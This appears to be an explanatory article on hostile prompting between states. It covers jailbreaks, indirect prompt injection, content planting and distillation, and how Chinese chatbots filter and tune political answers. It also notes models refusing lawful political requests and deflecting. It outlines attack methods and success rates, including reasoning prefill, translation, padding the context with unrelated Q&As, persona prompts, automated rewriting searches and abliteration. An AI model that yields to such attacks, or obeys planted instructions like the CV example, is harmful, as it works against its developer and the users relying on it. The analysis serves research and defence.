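# Hostile Prompting of Foreign AI Models in Information Conflicts Between States

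## What counts as hostile prompting between states?

Hostile prompting means writing input meant to make an AI language model act against the wishes of its developer or user. People now routinely use models built by companies in other countries, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from the United States, or DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM from China. Developers train these models to refuse to help with crimes such as hacking. As *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) points out, companies in China must also follow content rules, some of them political. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square and no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh", the bear whose name Chinese internet users have used to mock President Xi Jinping.

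Governments, companies, activists and researchers all have reasons to get past a foreign model's restrictions, or to turn the model against the people who rely on it. Only some of these efforts are part of a conflict between states, and telling which ones takes some knowledge of how a chatbot handles instructions.

### One stream of text

A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The formula has no term for who wrote each token. To produce a chatbot's answer, the software picks a next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

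Several parties write the input to a model. Before the model answers, software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation, and any web page, email or file the model has opened for the task. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as a single continuous stream. Developers divide it with role tags, short markers that label a stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or an outside tool. The tags also indicate priority. System instructions take precedence over the user's, and the model should treat a retrieved page as information rather than as instructions.

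OpenAI publishes its own ranking of instructions, called the "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company gives each instruction a level of authority because its own instructions and those from outside developers and users can conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI currently sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

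A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained or told it to refuse. Jailbreaks exploit a weakness in how models learn to refuse. Developers use examples and feedback to adjust a model's parameters until it is likely to refuse a forbidden request. This produces a strong tendency to refuse, within the same calculation that produces every other answer. (Many services also add blocking software around the model, which works differently.) NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts manual jailbreak techniques into two families. One sets a model's training goals against each other, such as following instructions and refusing forbidden requests. The other puts a request into a form that the model's general training covered but its safety training did not, such as a less common language, so the model can still understand the request but doesn't refuse it.

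A false pretext can be enough to make a prompt hostile. In *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, Joyce (2025) recounts how a hacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that someone had already broken into. Gemini declined. The hacker then posed as a contestant in a security competition, got useful help, and kept using the same story for weeks.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a page, file or message that the model reads while working for someone else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI model to approve the application. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command.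 Programmers fixed that problem by making the database treat the typed text strictly as data. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such division to enforce, and David C thinks a complete fix may never come. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a general proof that perfect prevention is impossible while a model represents instructions and data in one shared space and nothing enforces a separation between them.

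Hostile prompting cannot be prevented perfectly, but it can still be difficult. NIST found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. Newer Chinese models have held up better. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing laboratory inside NIST, found that no publicly available hijacking attack worked on that model. Such results need some caution, because a model can pass either because it treats the retrieved page only as data or because it was trained on similar attacks. Ye and colleagues think the second explanation fits current defences better, citing studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark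 results. A government with time and staff should therefore expect to succeed more often than someone who copies an attack from the internet.

### Planted claims and copied answers

Two other practices look similar from a distance and work differently.

Content planting means publishing text online that contains claims but no instructions, so that models learn or retrieve it. NIST describes some of the routes. An attacker can buy web domains that a training dataset still lists and replace their contents, or slip a document into the database that a chatbot consults before answering. A model that then repeats the planted claim has followed the instructions of its developer and user, but relied on a bad source. This requires a different remedy, because separating commands from data does not stop a false statement that the model correctly treats as data. If the same page also contains a hidden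 command, the case becomes indirect prompt injection, examples of which researchers have already found on thousands of web pages. NIST's guide also describes a less clear case between the two, in which text planted in training data gives a model a secret trigger phrase that later works as a jailbreak.

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. The copier may send ordinary mathematics problems and programming tasks, which the model answers normally. It needs a jailbreak only to get something the model withholds. The developer objects to the number of prompts and how the copier uses the answers. Distillation has also become a grievance between governments. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the committee's earlier conclusion that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to build its R1 model from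 OpenAI's.

Both practices therefore fall outside hostile prompting in the strict sense. They still belong in any account of these conflicts, because a state can use them instead of hostile prompting to shape what foreigners read or to catch up with a rival's technology.

### Three questions for sorting cases

Any given case can be placed by asking who writes the input, whose model receives it, and what the writer wants.

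The writer of a prompt may be a state body, a company, an activist or a researcher. The wording doesn't show which, so attribution (establishing who carried out an act and for whom) is as difficult here as in the rest of computer security. Joyce ties some misuse of Gemini to government-backed groups, but names no state behind the user who posed as a contestant. A ministry's paid contractor counts as the ministry, but an activist who merely shares its opinions does not.

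A model can be tied to more than one country, because the developer, the company running the servers and the person asking the question may be in three different places. Suppose an American chatbot misleads Polish readers because a third country's government hid instructions in a web page. Both the American and Polish governments have grounds to complain, since the flaw is in an American product and the harm occurred in Poland, but they may not want the same response.

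What the writer wants largely determines the method, and also who suffers:

| What the writer seeks | Usual method | Who bears the effect | Hostile prompting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden answer | Jailbreak | The developer, and any government whose rules it follows | Yes |
| Propaganda text | A plain request; a jailbreak if the model refuses | The audience that later reads the text | Only if the writer sets out to defeat a refusal |
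| Control over what other users are told | Indirect prompt injection or content planting | Those users | Injection yes, planting no |
| A copied ability | Distillation | The developer | Only if the copier also breaks the model's restrictions |

A case is an act between states when a state body writes, orders or pays for the input and the effect falls on another country's companies, officials or public. Hostile prompting can happen without such an act, and vice versa.

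### Three hard cases

A citizen may try to get a domestic chatbot to discuss a subject that the government has forbidden. If the model refuses the plain question and the citizen finds a wording that gets round the refusal, this is a jailbreak, and so hostile prompting. "Hostile" means that the prompting goes against the developer's wishes. It doesn't imply blame, and many readers will side with the citizen. The jailbreak is not an act between states, since a private person is using a domestic product. That would change if a foreign government wrote the prompts and distributed them to citizens, because a state would then be using another country's citizens to influence that country's public. The citizen may also need no trick. In Ozerov's test, GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, was asked whether China violates human rights, and its answer began with "Yes". A plain question that the model answers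 isn't hostile prompting, even if the authorities dislike the answer.

Tests of foreign models by government laboratories are harder to classify. CAISI runs such tests routinely, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counted five of its reports on Chinese models since January 2025. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI staff downloaded the model, ran it on CAISI's own servers, and gave it 30 malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. Z.ai had trained the model to refuse such requests, so the jailbreak half of the test is hostile prompting. CAISI's motive was measurement, but motive can't decide whether a test is hostile prompting, because an intelligence service rehearsing an operation would do the same thing.

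The better view is that the test was not also an act against China. CAISI states that it did not query Z.ai's service, and no user got a different answer because of the test. If the staff had sent the same jailbreaks to Z.ai's live service, a state body would have been interfering with a foreign company's operations, which would count as an act against China, though a minor one. Officials in Beijing could reasonably reply that the published reports are themselves part of the rivalry. NIST has also scored another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on how closely its answers in four languages match Communist Party talking points. But grading a foreign product in public is ordinary official criticism, and scoring a model's political answers requires no jailbreak.

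The last case is an official who uses a foreign chatbot for everyday work. Ulf Kristersson, as Sweden's prime minister, told reporters that he used ChatGPT to get a "second opinion" (Min, 2025, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). He also consulted the French chatbot Le Chat. TechSpot's *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots for insight* reports that the newspaper Aftonbladet attacked him for relying on powerful foreign technology firms, which is a complaint about dependence. Kristersson was using the products as their makers intended, so this was neither hostile prompting nor an act against the United States or France.

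The same reasoning applies to more objectionable requests. An official who asks a foreign model for a slanted article about a neighbouring country, and gets it at the first request, has broken no restriction. If the official's agency then spreads the article abroad under false names, it is running an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. The operation is plainly an act between states, but it involved no hostile prompting. An official can also be the victim of an indirect prompt injection if the assistant reads a web page carrying hidden instructions while it drafts the memo.

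### What open weights change

Hostile prompting is harder to observe with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Every jailbreak attempt on a closed service passes through the developer's computers, so Google could shut down the false contestant's accounts and use what it had seen to strengthen both Gemini and the software that screens requests. When someone runs a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer sees no failed attempts, has no account to close, and cannot repair the copy. The copy also does not come with any blocking software that the developer runs around its own service.

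Someone with a copy of an open-weight model may not need prompts at all, because they can edit the parameters that make it refuse. CAISI mentions "abliteration", a method of removing refusal behaviour this way, and treats its own jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. For a state that wants forbidden text from such a model, hostile prompting is one of several options and probably not the most convenient.

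An attacker can also use a private copy of a model to develop attacks on other models. Automated searches can use the copy's internal values to find strings of text that break its refusals, and NIST notes that such strings sometimes work on other models, including closed ones that the attacker can reach only through a paid connection. The closed model's developer sees only the finished attack and none of the testing on the private copy.

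Testing a private copy of a model reveals little about the filters on the live service, and CAISI warns that tests run against Z.ai's own service might give different results. A government that jailbreaks its own copy of Qwen also does not change what Qwen tells anyone else. By the test used for the hard cases, that government has not yet acted against another state. It does so when it publishes the text or uses the attack on a system that somebody else relies on.

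Published cases of states misusing foreign models will lean towards closed American services, whatever the real balance is, because companies that run closed services can read their own logs and sometimes publish what they find. Nobody can do the same for downloaded models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track, even though most of the users presumably had nothing to hide.

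## How are political restrictions built into a chatbot?

A company can restrict a chatbot's political answers by training the model or by adding other software around it. Political tuning refers to restrictions that the developer trains into the model, so every downloaded copy includes them. A service filter is a separate program, normally run on the company's servers, that blocks questions, search results or answers. The two look the same to a user who asks about Tiananmen Square and gets an apology instead of an answer.

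### The path of a question

The traffic between a user's browser and the company can reveal which of the two was used. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recorded that traffic for five Chinese services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive questions, and prepared each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. From 9 to 16 March 2025, an automated browser submitted all 240 versions to each service five times.

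An input filter scans a user's question before the service looks anything up or the model starts to reply. On DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, this filter blocked the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" when it was asked in Chinese. All four filters also blocked a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the killings. DeepSeek's page displayed a message with no warning attached, and only the network traffic showed that it came from a filter rather than the model.

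A less sensitive question moves on to the search step, where the service may look for web pages to draw on. Baidu-Chat blocked at the input stage only once in the study, but it often blocked questions during the search step, after choosing its search terms and before returning any results. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also blocked some questions after the search results came back.

Next the model writes its answer, and the service sends it to the browser a few words at a time while an output filter checks it. If the filter finds something forbidden, it cuts the answer off and replaces it with an error message. In one test, Qwen correctly answered the question "Who is the leader of China?" by naming Xi Jinping. The whole reply reached the user's computer, but the page displayed a warning about inappropriate content instead.

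The four services that relied on input filters blocked the same questions in all five runs. Output filters blocked 349 questions at least once, counting each service separately, but only 29 of those in every run. They were less consistent because the model writes a new answer to the same question each time, and a sensitive name may or may not appear in it.

Many of the blocked answers leaked to the user's machine. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that arrived before the cut was on average nearly as long as a complete answer. Baidu-Chat sent the full answer and hid most of it on the page. Search links leaked as well, including links to Wikipedia and the New York Times, which users in mainland China can't normally open. Few people inspect their own network traffic, so the leaks probably help few users, but they show that the model had answered and that separate software removed the answer.

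Strictness varied widely between companies. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, while Doubao blocked only 14. Doubao's low count doesn't show that it answers freely, because its model may decline or change the subject without triggering a filter. The input filters in Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. Smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan showed the same kinds of blocking. The researchers report no tests from mainland China, where users may face stricter filters, and companies update these services often.

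Ablove and colleagues also found that the models themselves refused some questions, but inconsistently. A question that drew such a refusal did so in about three runs out of five. When they asked Qwen why foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his job, it described a routine staff rotation in one run and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair in the other four. They conclude that training alone is too unreliable for companies with strict legal duties, which therefore add filters.

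### What the Chinese rules demand

Those duties rest largely on the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued jointly and which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that may harm national security. The *Interim Measures* do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. On that wording, a chatbot offered only abroad would be exempt. Researchers abroad may therefore have met filters partly because companies run one system for all users.

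TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 risks in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which companies use for the safety assessment they submit to regulators. The first eight risks are classed as violations of core socialist values. They include inciting subversion of state power, harming the image of the state and undermining national unity, as well as terrorism and pornography. Most of the other risks, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement, would be familiar to Western developers.

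| What the company prepares | Recommended size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 words, updated weekly | None |
| Test questions covering all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers to a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 95% refusals in a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500 | At most 5% refusals in a sample of 300 |

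The questions that a model should not refuse cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China. The model has to answer many of them acceptably, which gives the developer a reason to train in approved answers as well as refusals.

The rules call for both tuning and filtering. TC260 defines model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing, so a model that gives too many unacceptable answers in testing fails even if a filter would have blocked them. The service must also screen what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means. If someone enters illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day, the company must take measures such as suspending the service.

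China has since based a national standard on this document. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. It keeps the same pass marks, with the 90% floor in the main text and the question banks and refusal rates now in an appendix of reference methods. Companies may set their own limit on forbidden inputs if they announce it. The test questions must cover every language the service supports, including English. If a model runs on the user's own device, the device needs a built-in module that checks answers against a keyword list, which is an exception to the rule that filters stay on the server. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

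Much of what the Chinese rules prohibit is not specific to China. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese and scored the answers against the 2024 requirements. Five of the 11 foreign models passed, including versions of Claude and GPT. Chinese models scored higher on average in every category, but the gap was widest on questions about China's constitution and core socialist values, and narrow on commercial wrongdoing. A refusal can count as compliant, so a foreign model that refuses readily may pass without having learned Communist Party doctrine.

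### What training leaves in the model

That overlap makes it easy to overestimate political tuning. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two kinds of censorship. "Global" censorship covers requests that models from many developers refuse, such as instructions for making weapons. Censorship is "local" when one model withholds or distorts answers that comparable models give. The paper reports that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Many of these prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting, so a high refusal rate on the set is weak evidence of Chinese political censorship.

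To build a better set, the team began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that China Digital Times, an independent news site, had archived. They listed 96 sensitive topics and gathered questions on them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that DeepSeek's R1 censored, which left 10,030 prompts. Because the team chose these prompts for being censored, they don't show how often R1 censors. A new batch of 2,880 questions, 30 for each topic, gives a better indication. R1 censored every question on 66 of the 96 topics, and about two-thirds of those on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign.

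R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of the 10,030 cases and declined to answer in the other 2.7%, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of them. A question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, produced a statement that the island had always belonged to China and would certainly be reunited with it. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but in these cases it skipped that step.

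The version of R1 that DeepSeek released for people to run on their own machines behaved the same way. The behaviour must therefore be in the model's parameters, since a filter on DeepSeek's servers would not affect those copies. Other DeepSeek models behaved differently. DeepSeek-V3, running on Microsoft's cloud service, censored about 13% of the same prompts, and six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 censored 0.3% or less. Political tuning thus depends on how the developer trained each model, and the country of origin is a poor guide to it.

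Adding such tuning takes little work. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell. It also began to censor questions on sensitive subjects that the 30 answers had not mentioned.

Some cases cannot be assigned to one layer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's API to ask R1 for comments on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored in the news. Twelve topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank, which suggests a filter. On another 72 (11.1%), R1 discussed the topic in its reasoning but used none of the topic's key terms in its final answer. Tuning could cause this, but so could a hidden step between the reasoning and the answer,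 which DeepSeek's technical report does not rule out. The share of suppressed answers is probably higher than 11%, because this measure misses slanted answers that repeat the key terms.

Slant is the hardest part to detect and perhaps to remove. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked R1 in Chinese how many children died in badly built schools during the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. R1 gave no number and described the government's rescue work and sorrow, much as Chinese state media did at the time. A smaller downloaded version followed the same pattern, though programmers had altered it to be "uncensored". When the researchers asked that version in English how many people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese, it gave a figure and then cast doubt on it, but it answered a similar question about Scottish identity without doing so. The group tried only a few questions,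 so the results show that slant can survive in a downloaded copy but not how common it is.

### Which requests the models refuse

To find out what triggers a refusal, a researcher can change one detail of a request and keep the rest the same. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 216 political requests about lawful, nonviolent activity. Some asked for help expressing an opinion and others for help organising people, and the cause could be for or against the government. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, and only the city names and the word for the government differed between them.

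| Requests in English | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four US models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising people (all settings) | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Expressing an opinion (all settings) | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a peaceful petition in a Canadian city. When asked for a plan for Chinese cities, it declined and referred the user to official channels.

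The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise support for the government, but only 23.6% of requests to express it. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worry less about criticism than about people acting together. The models were less selective than those censors, however, and refused about 42% of requests that only criticised a government. Most could still recognise pure criticism. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, and three of the four correctly labelled 95% of the purely critical ones. Developers may accept unnecessary refusals because regulators punish them less than forbidden answers. Training against other kinds of harm may also have made the models refuse more political requests, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

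The American models showed a smaller version of the same pattern. They refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in democracies, including those set in American cities, so they were evidently not shielding the US government. They may have learned to treat political organising in China as dangerous for the user, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

The gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. The gap was smaller in Chinese partly because the Chinese models often switched from refusal to deflection, an answer that withholds the requested help without openly refusing. Deflections made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese, but it remains smaller than in English. The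 effect of organising was nearly the same in both languages.

Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's filter as refusals, so the 86.1% mixes filtering with tuning. A smaller gap between China and foreign countries also appeared in two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, which suggests that at least some of it comes from training. The study's evidence is much stronger for a specific sensitivity to political activity in China than for the broader belief that Chinese models are unusually strict about politics in general, which it supports only weakly. In a separate comparison of political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, the Chinese models refused relatively more of the political ones, but the difference was well within what chance could produce with eight models, and it vanished when the researchers left out two of the American ones.

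### Political rules in the United States

The US government has also set a political rule for language models, but through its purchasing. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets two principles for models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires that it not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user's prompt calls for them.

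The memo carries out an order that President Trump issued in July 2025 against what he calls "woke" AI. It required agencies to bring existing contracts into line and update their internal policies by 11 March 2026, according to Government Executive (2025). In a May 2026 letter, the Department of Energy (2026) applied the principles to its own purchases. A company that breaks them could lose federal contracts, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

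A company that lost an American government contract could still offer the same chatbot to the public. In China a company can lose the right to operate, and in July 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered at least two AI services to close because they had not met the legal requirements. The American principles also target slanted answers and name no subjects that a model must refuse, whereas under the Chinese standard a model should refuse some questions and answer others acceptably. But the American rule lets officials judge what counts as ideological, and a company that sells one model to everybody might adjust it for all its users to keep a government contract.

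## How well do political restrictions withstand hostile prompting?

A user who keeps rewording a forbidden question will usually get a Chinese model to answer it eventually. Published success rates vary widely, however. In one test nearly every attack worked, while in another a hostile prompt made Chinese models refuse more often. Most of the difference comes from how researchers chose the questions, ran the attacks and defined success. Very little of the evidence covers chatbots with their service filters switched on, which are what people in China normally use.

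### Two measures of a restriction

The native refusal rate, r, is the share of requests that a model refuses when asked plainly. The conditional attack success rate, c, is the share of those refused requests that the model answers under hostile prompting. The share of all requests that a persistent user can get answered depends on both rates and equals (1 − r) + r × c.

Here is an invented example, in which two models receive the same 100 requests:

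| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered when asked plainly | 20 | 50 |
| Refused when asked plainly | 80 | 50 |
| Share of refusals that an attack overcomes | 75% | 20% |
| Refused requests obtained by attack | 60 | 10 |
| Obtainable in total | 80 | 60 |

A persistent user gets 80 answers from model A and 60 from model B, although model A would rank as the stricter of the two in a test that used only plain questions.

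The conditional rate has its own weaknesses. It depends on the attack, and a failed attack shows only that this attacker found nothing within the time or number of attempts allowed. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the rate as a lower bound on how easily a model gives way. The rate also covers different requests for each model. If a model refuses only the most extreme requests, attackers test it only on those, which its developer may have trained it hardest to refuse.

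### An automated search for weak points

The attack test by Liu and colleagues was separate from their experiment with Chinese, foreign and invented cities. It used 144 requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election, planning a military coup, spying on a population or persecuting an ethnic group. The results measure how firmly models hold to a political refusal, but they don't directly measure censorship. Most people would want a model to refuse to plan a coup, and that refusal doesn't censor criticism of the Chinese government.

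Whenever a model refused, a program rewrote the request using a fixed set of techniques. It could reframe the task, assign the model a persona, ask indirectly, switch languages or disguise sensitive words. A second model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on how fully it satisfied the original request. The program used those scores to favour the techniques that were working against that model, and stopped when a reply scored 10 or after 64 attempts.

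The search overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' refusals in English:

| Share of refusals overcome | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.5% | 26.6% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.6% | 77.1% | 84.4% |
| Doubao | 69.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 67.6% | 50.7% | 38.5% |
| *Four Chinese models* | 74.5% | 60.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 73.9% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 70.7% | 60.4% |
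| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 34.6% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 31.9% |
| *Four US models* | 40.7% | 48.0% | 52.1% |

The gap between the two countries is mostly due to Claude and Gemini. Both OpenAI models abandoned their refusals about as often as the Chinese models did. Language had a large but inconsistent effect. DeepSeek was weakest in English and strongest in French, while Doubao was weakest in French and strongest in English. Claude abandoned nearly four times as many of its refusals in Chinese as in English, so a developer that tests mainly in English could badly overestimate how well its model withstands hostile prompting.

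Across the models, strictness and robustness were essentially unrelated. Gemini's low conditional rate can be misleading, because in another part of the study it openly refused only 21% of 58 similar requests, so a user would seldom have needed a jailbreak. The researchers describe Gemini as fairly strict, but their measure also counts weak or partial answers. Claude refused 88% of the same 58 requests and was the only one of the eight models that clearly did well on both strictness and robustness.

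Liu and colleagues call their attack results preliminary because AI reviewers did the coding and the team had not finished checking it. The exact percentages may change, but coding errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 8% to 87%.

### Attacks on censored history

The 10,030 censored prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected are closer to censorship in the ordinary sense. R1 tends to skip its reasoning on sensitive subjects, so to get past the restriction, the researchers wrote the first few words of the reasoning themselves, repeating them if necessary until the model continued.

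This recovered an answer to 97.86% of the prompts, and two repetitions were enough for most of them. In 202 of the 215 failures, R1 reasoned at length but still refused or gave a stock reply. The political tuning seems to have depended on R1 skipping straight to an approved answer, and to have had little effect when it didn't. These figures don't measure how accurate the recovered answers were.

The method has practical limits. The team ran a downloaded copy of R1 with no external DeepSeek filter, and they could write the opening of the model's output, which a chat window doesn't normally allow. DeepSeek has also released several models since R1 came out in January 2025.

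The same study also found that translating prompts, which requires no special access, got some of them past R1's restrictions. When all the prompts were translated, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. In tests by NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers showed a similar pattern, matching about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Developers appear to put most of their political tuning into the languages they expect regulators and users to check.

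Newer models do not resist hostile prompting much better. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested several Chinese open-weight models with 90 questions on 12 censored topics. They also applied a stricter test of success. Avoiding a refusal counted for little, and they checked each answer against more than 1,500 facts, which they had extracted from the answers of an uncensored American model and verified with another.

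The three largest models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty when asked plainly. Two simple methods raised the scores sharply. One was to fill the conversation with 16 unrelated factual questions and answers before asking the sensitive question. The other was to drop the usual chat format and have the model continue a document in which an unbiased AI replies to the question. Both methods reduced refusals and false statements and led the models to state many more true facts, but neither eliminated falsehoods.

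It is unclear why the 16 examples work. In tests on smaller Qwen models, random chat worked nearly as well as honest factual answers. The developers seem to have trained the models mainly on sensitive questions asked at the start of a conversation, and the effect of that training seems to weaken when other material comes first. Some attacks backfired. When the researchers had the smaller models continue the user's side of the conversation, which had worked on other models, the answers became less honest than with no attack.

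The choice of questions probably makes the attacks look somewhat more effective than they are. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and kept those that one of the Qwen models answered least accurately, preferring questions it sometimes answered truthfully to ones it always refused. They leave open whether the attacks work because Chinese developers train censorship weakly or because even the best current models cannot resist this kind of attack. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 suggest that the second explanation is at least part of the reason.

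### Why one test found the opposite

Cui and colleagues used fixed prompts in Chinese, apparently on their 203 questions about China's constitution. They asked each question plainly, then added an instruction that gave the model a dangerous persona, and finally added a demand that it answer. They scored separately whether the answer conformed to Chinese content rules and whether the model refused.

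| | Plain question | Persona added | Persona and demand to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming answers, Chinese models | 96.99% | 98.80% | 90.60% |
| Conforming answers, other models | 88.60% | 75.40% | 61.40% |
| Refusals, Chinese models | 80.29% | 97.98% | 90.59% |
| Refusals, other models | 88.80% | 88.20% | 76.60% |

Chinese models appear far more robust than foreign ones here, contrary to the results of the automated search. The persona evidently raised the Chinese models' refusal rate from 80% to 98%. Even after the demand to answer, they refused more often than they had refused the plain question, so the jailbreak made them less likely to answer.

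Differences between the attacks explain much of the conflict between these findings. Cui's team gave every model the same two fixed additions, whereas the automated search could try 64 versions and use each reply to improve later ones. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, 64 attempts would succeed about 73% of the time (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model could resist almost any single prompt and still answer most of the questions it normally refuses when an attacker keeps trying.

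The tests also defined success differently. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the user got the requested help. Cui and colleagues measured whether answers obeyed Chinese rules, which an answer can break without helping the user. With the persona added, foreign models refused 88.2% of the questions but only 75.4% of their answers conformed, so at least one answer in eight must have counted as both a refusal and a breach. Many of these were presumably partial refusals that said something forbidden before or after declining.

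The questions also differed. They concerned help with a coup, the history of Tiananmen and the text of China's constitution, and developers have reasons to guard each subject differently.

Finally, Anthropic and Google did not train their models to uphold the Chinese constitution, so the foreign models had no Chinese political restriction for the prompts to break. The prompts lowered these models' conformity from 88.6% to 61.4%, perhaps by weakening some general caution that happened to satisfy Chinese rules. In this test, only the figures for Chinese models show how well censorship holds, and they show that crude prompts can fail to break it.

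### Services with their filters on

Neither the R1 jailbreak nor the tests by Casademunt and colleagues had to get past a consumer chatbot's filters. The search by Liu and colleagues came closer to doing so, because it sometimes had to get past a platform's filter as well as the model. They counted content blocks by the companies' platforms as refusals, and Qwen's platform produced some. But a developer's paid connection may have lighter filtering than the public website or app.

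To work on a filtered chatbot, a jailbreak has to pass the input filter, get the model to answer, and produce an answer that the output filter does not recognise. Ablove and colleagues found that input filters were consistent, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a blocked question and has to reword it. Output filters were much less consistent, so repeating the question would sometimes have avoided the block.

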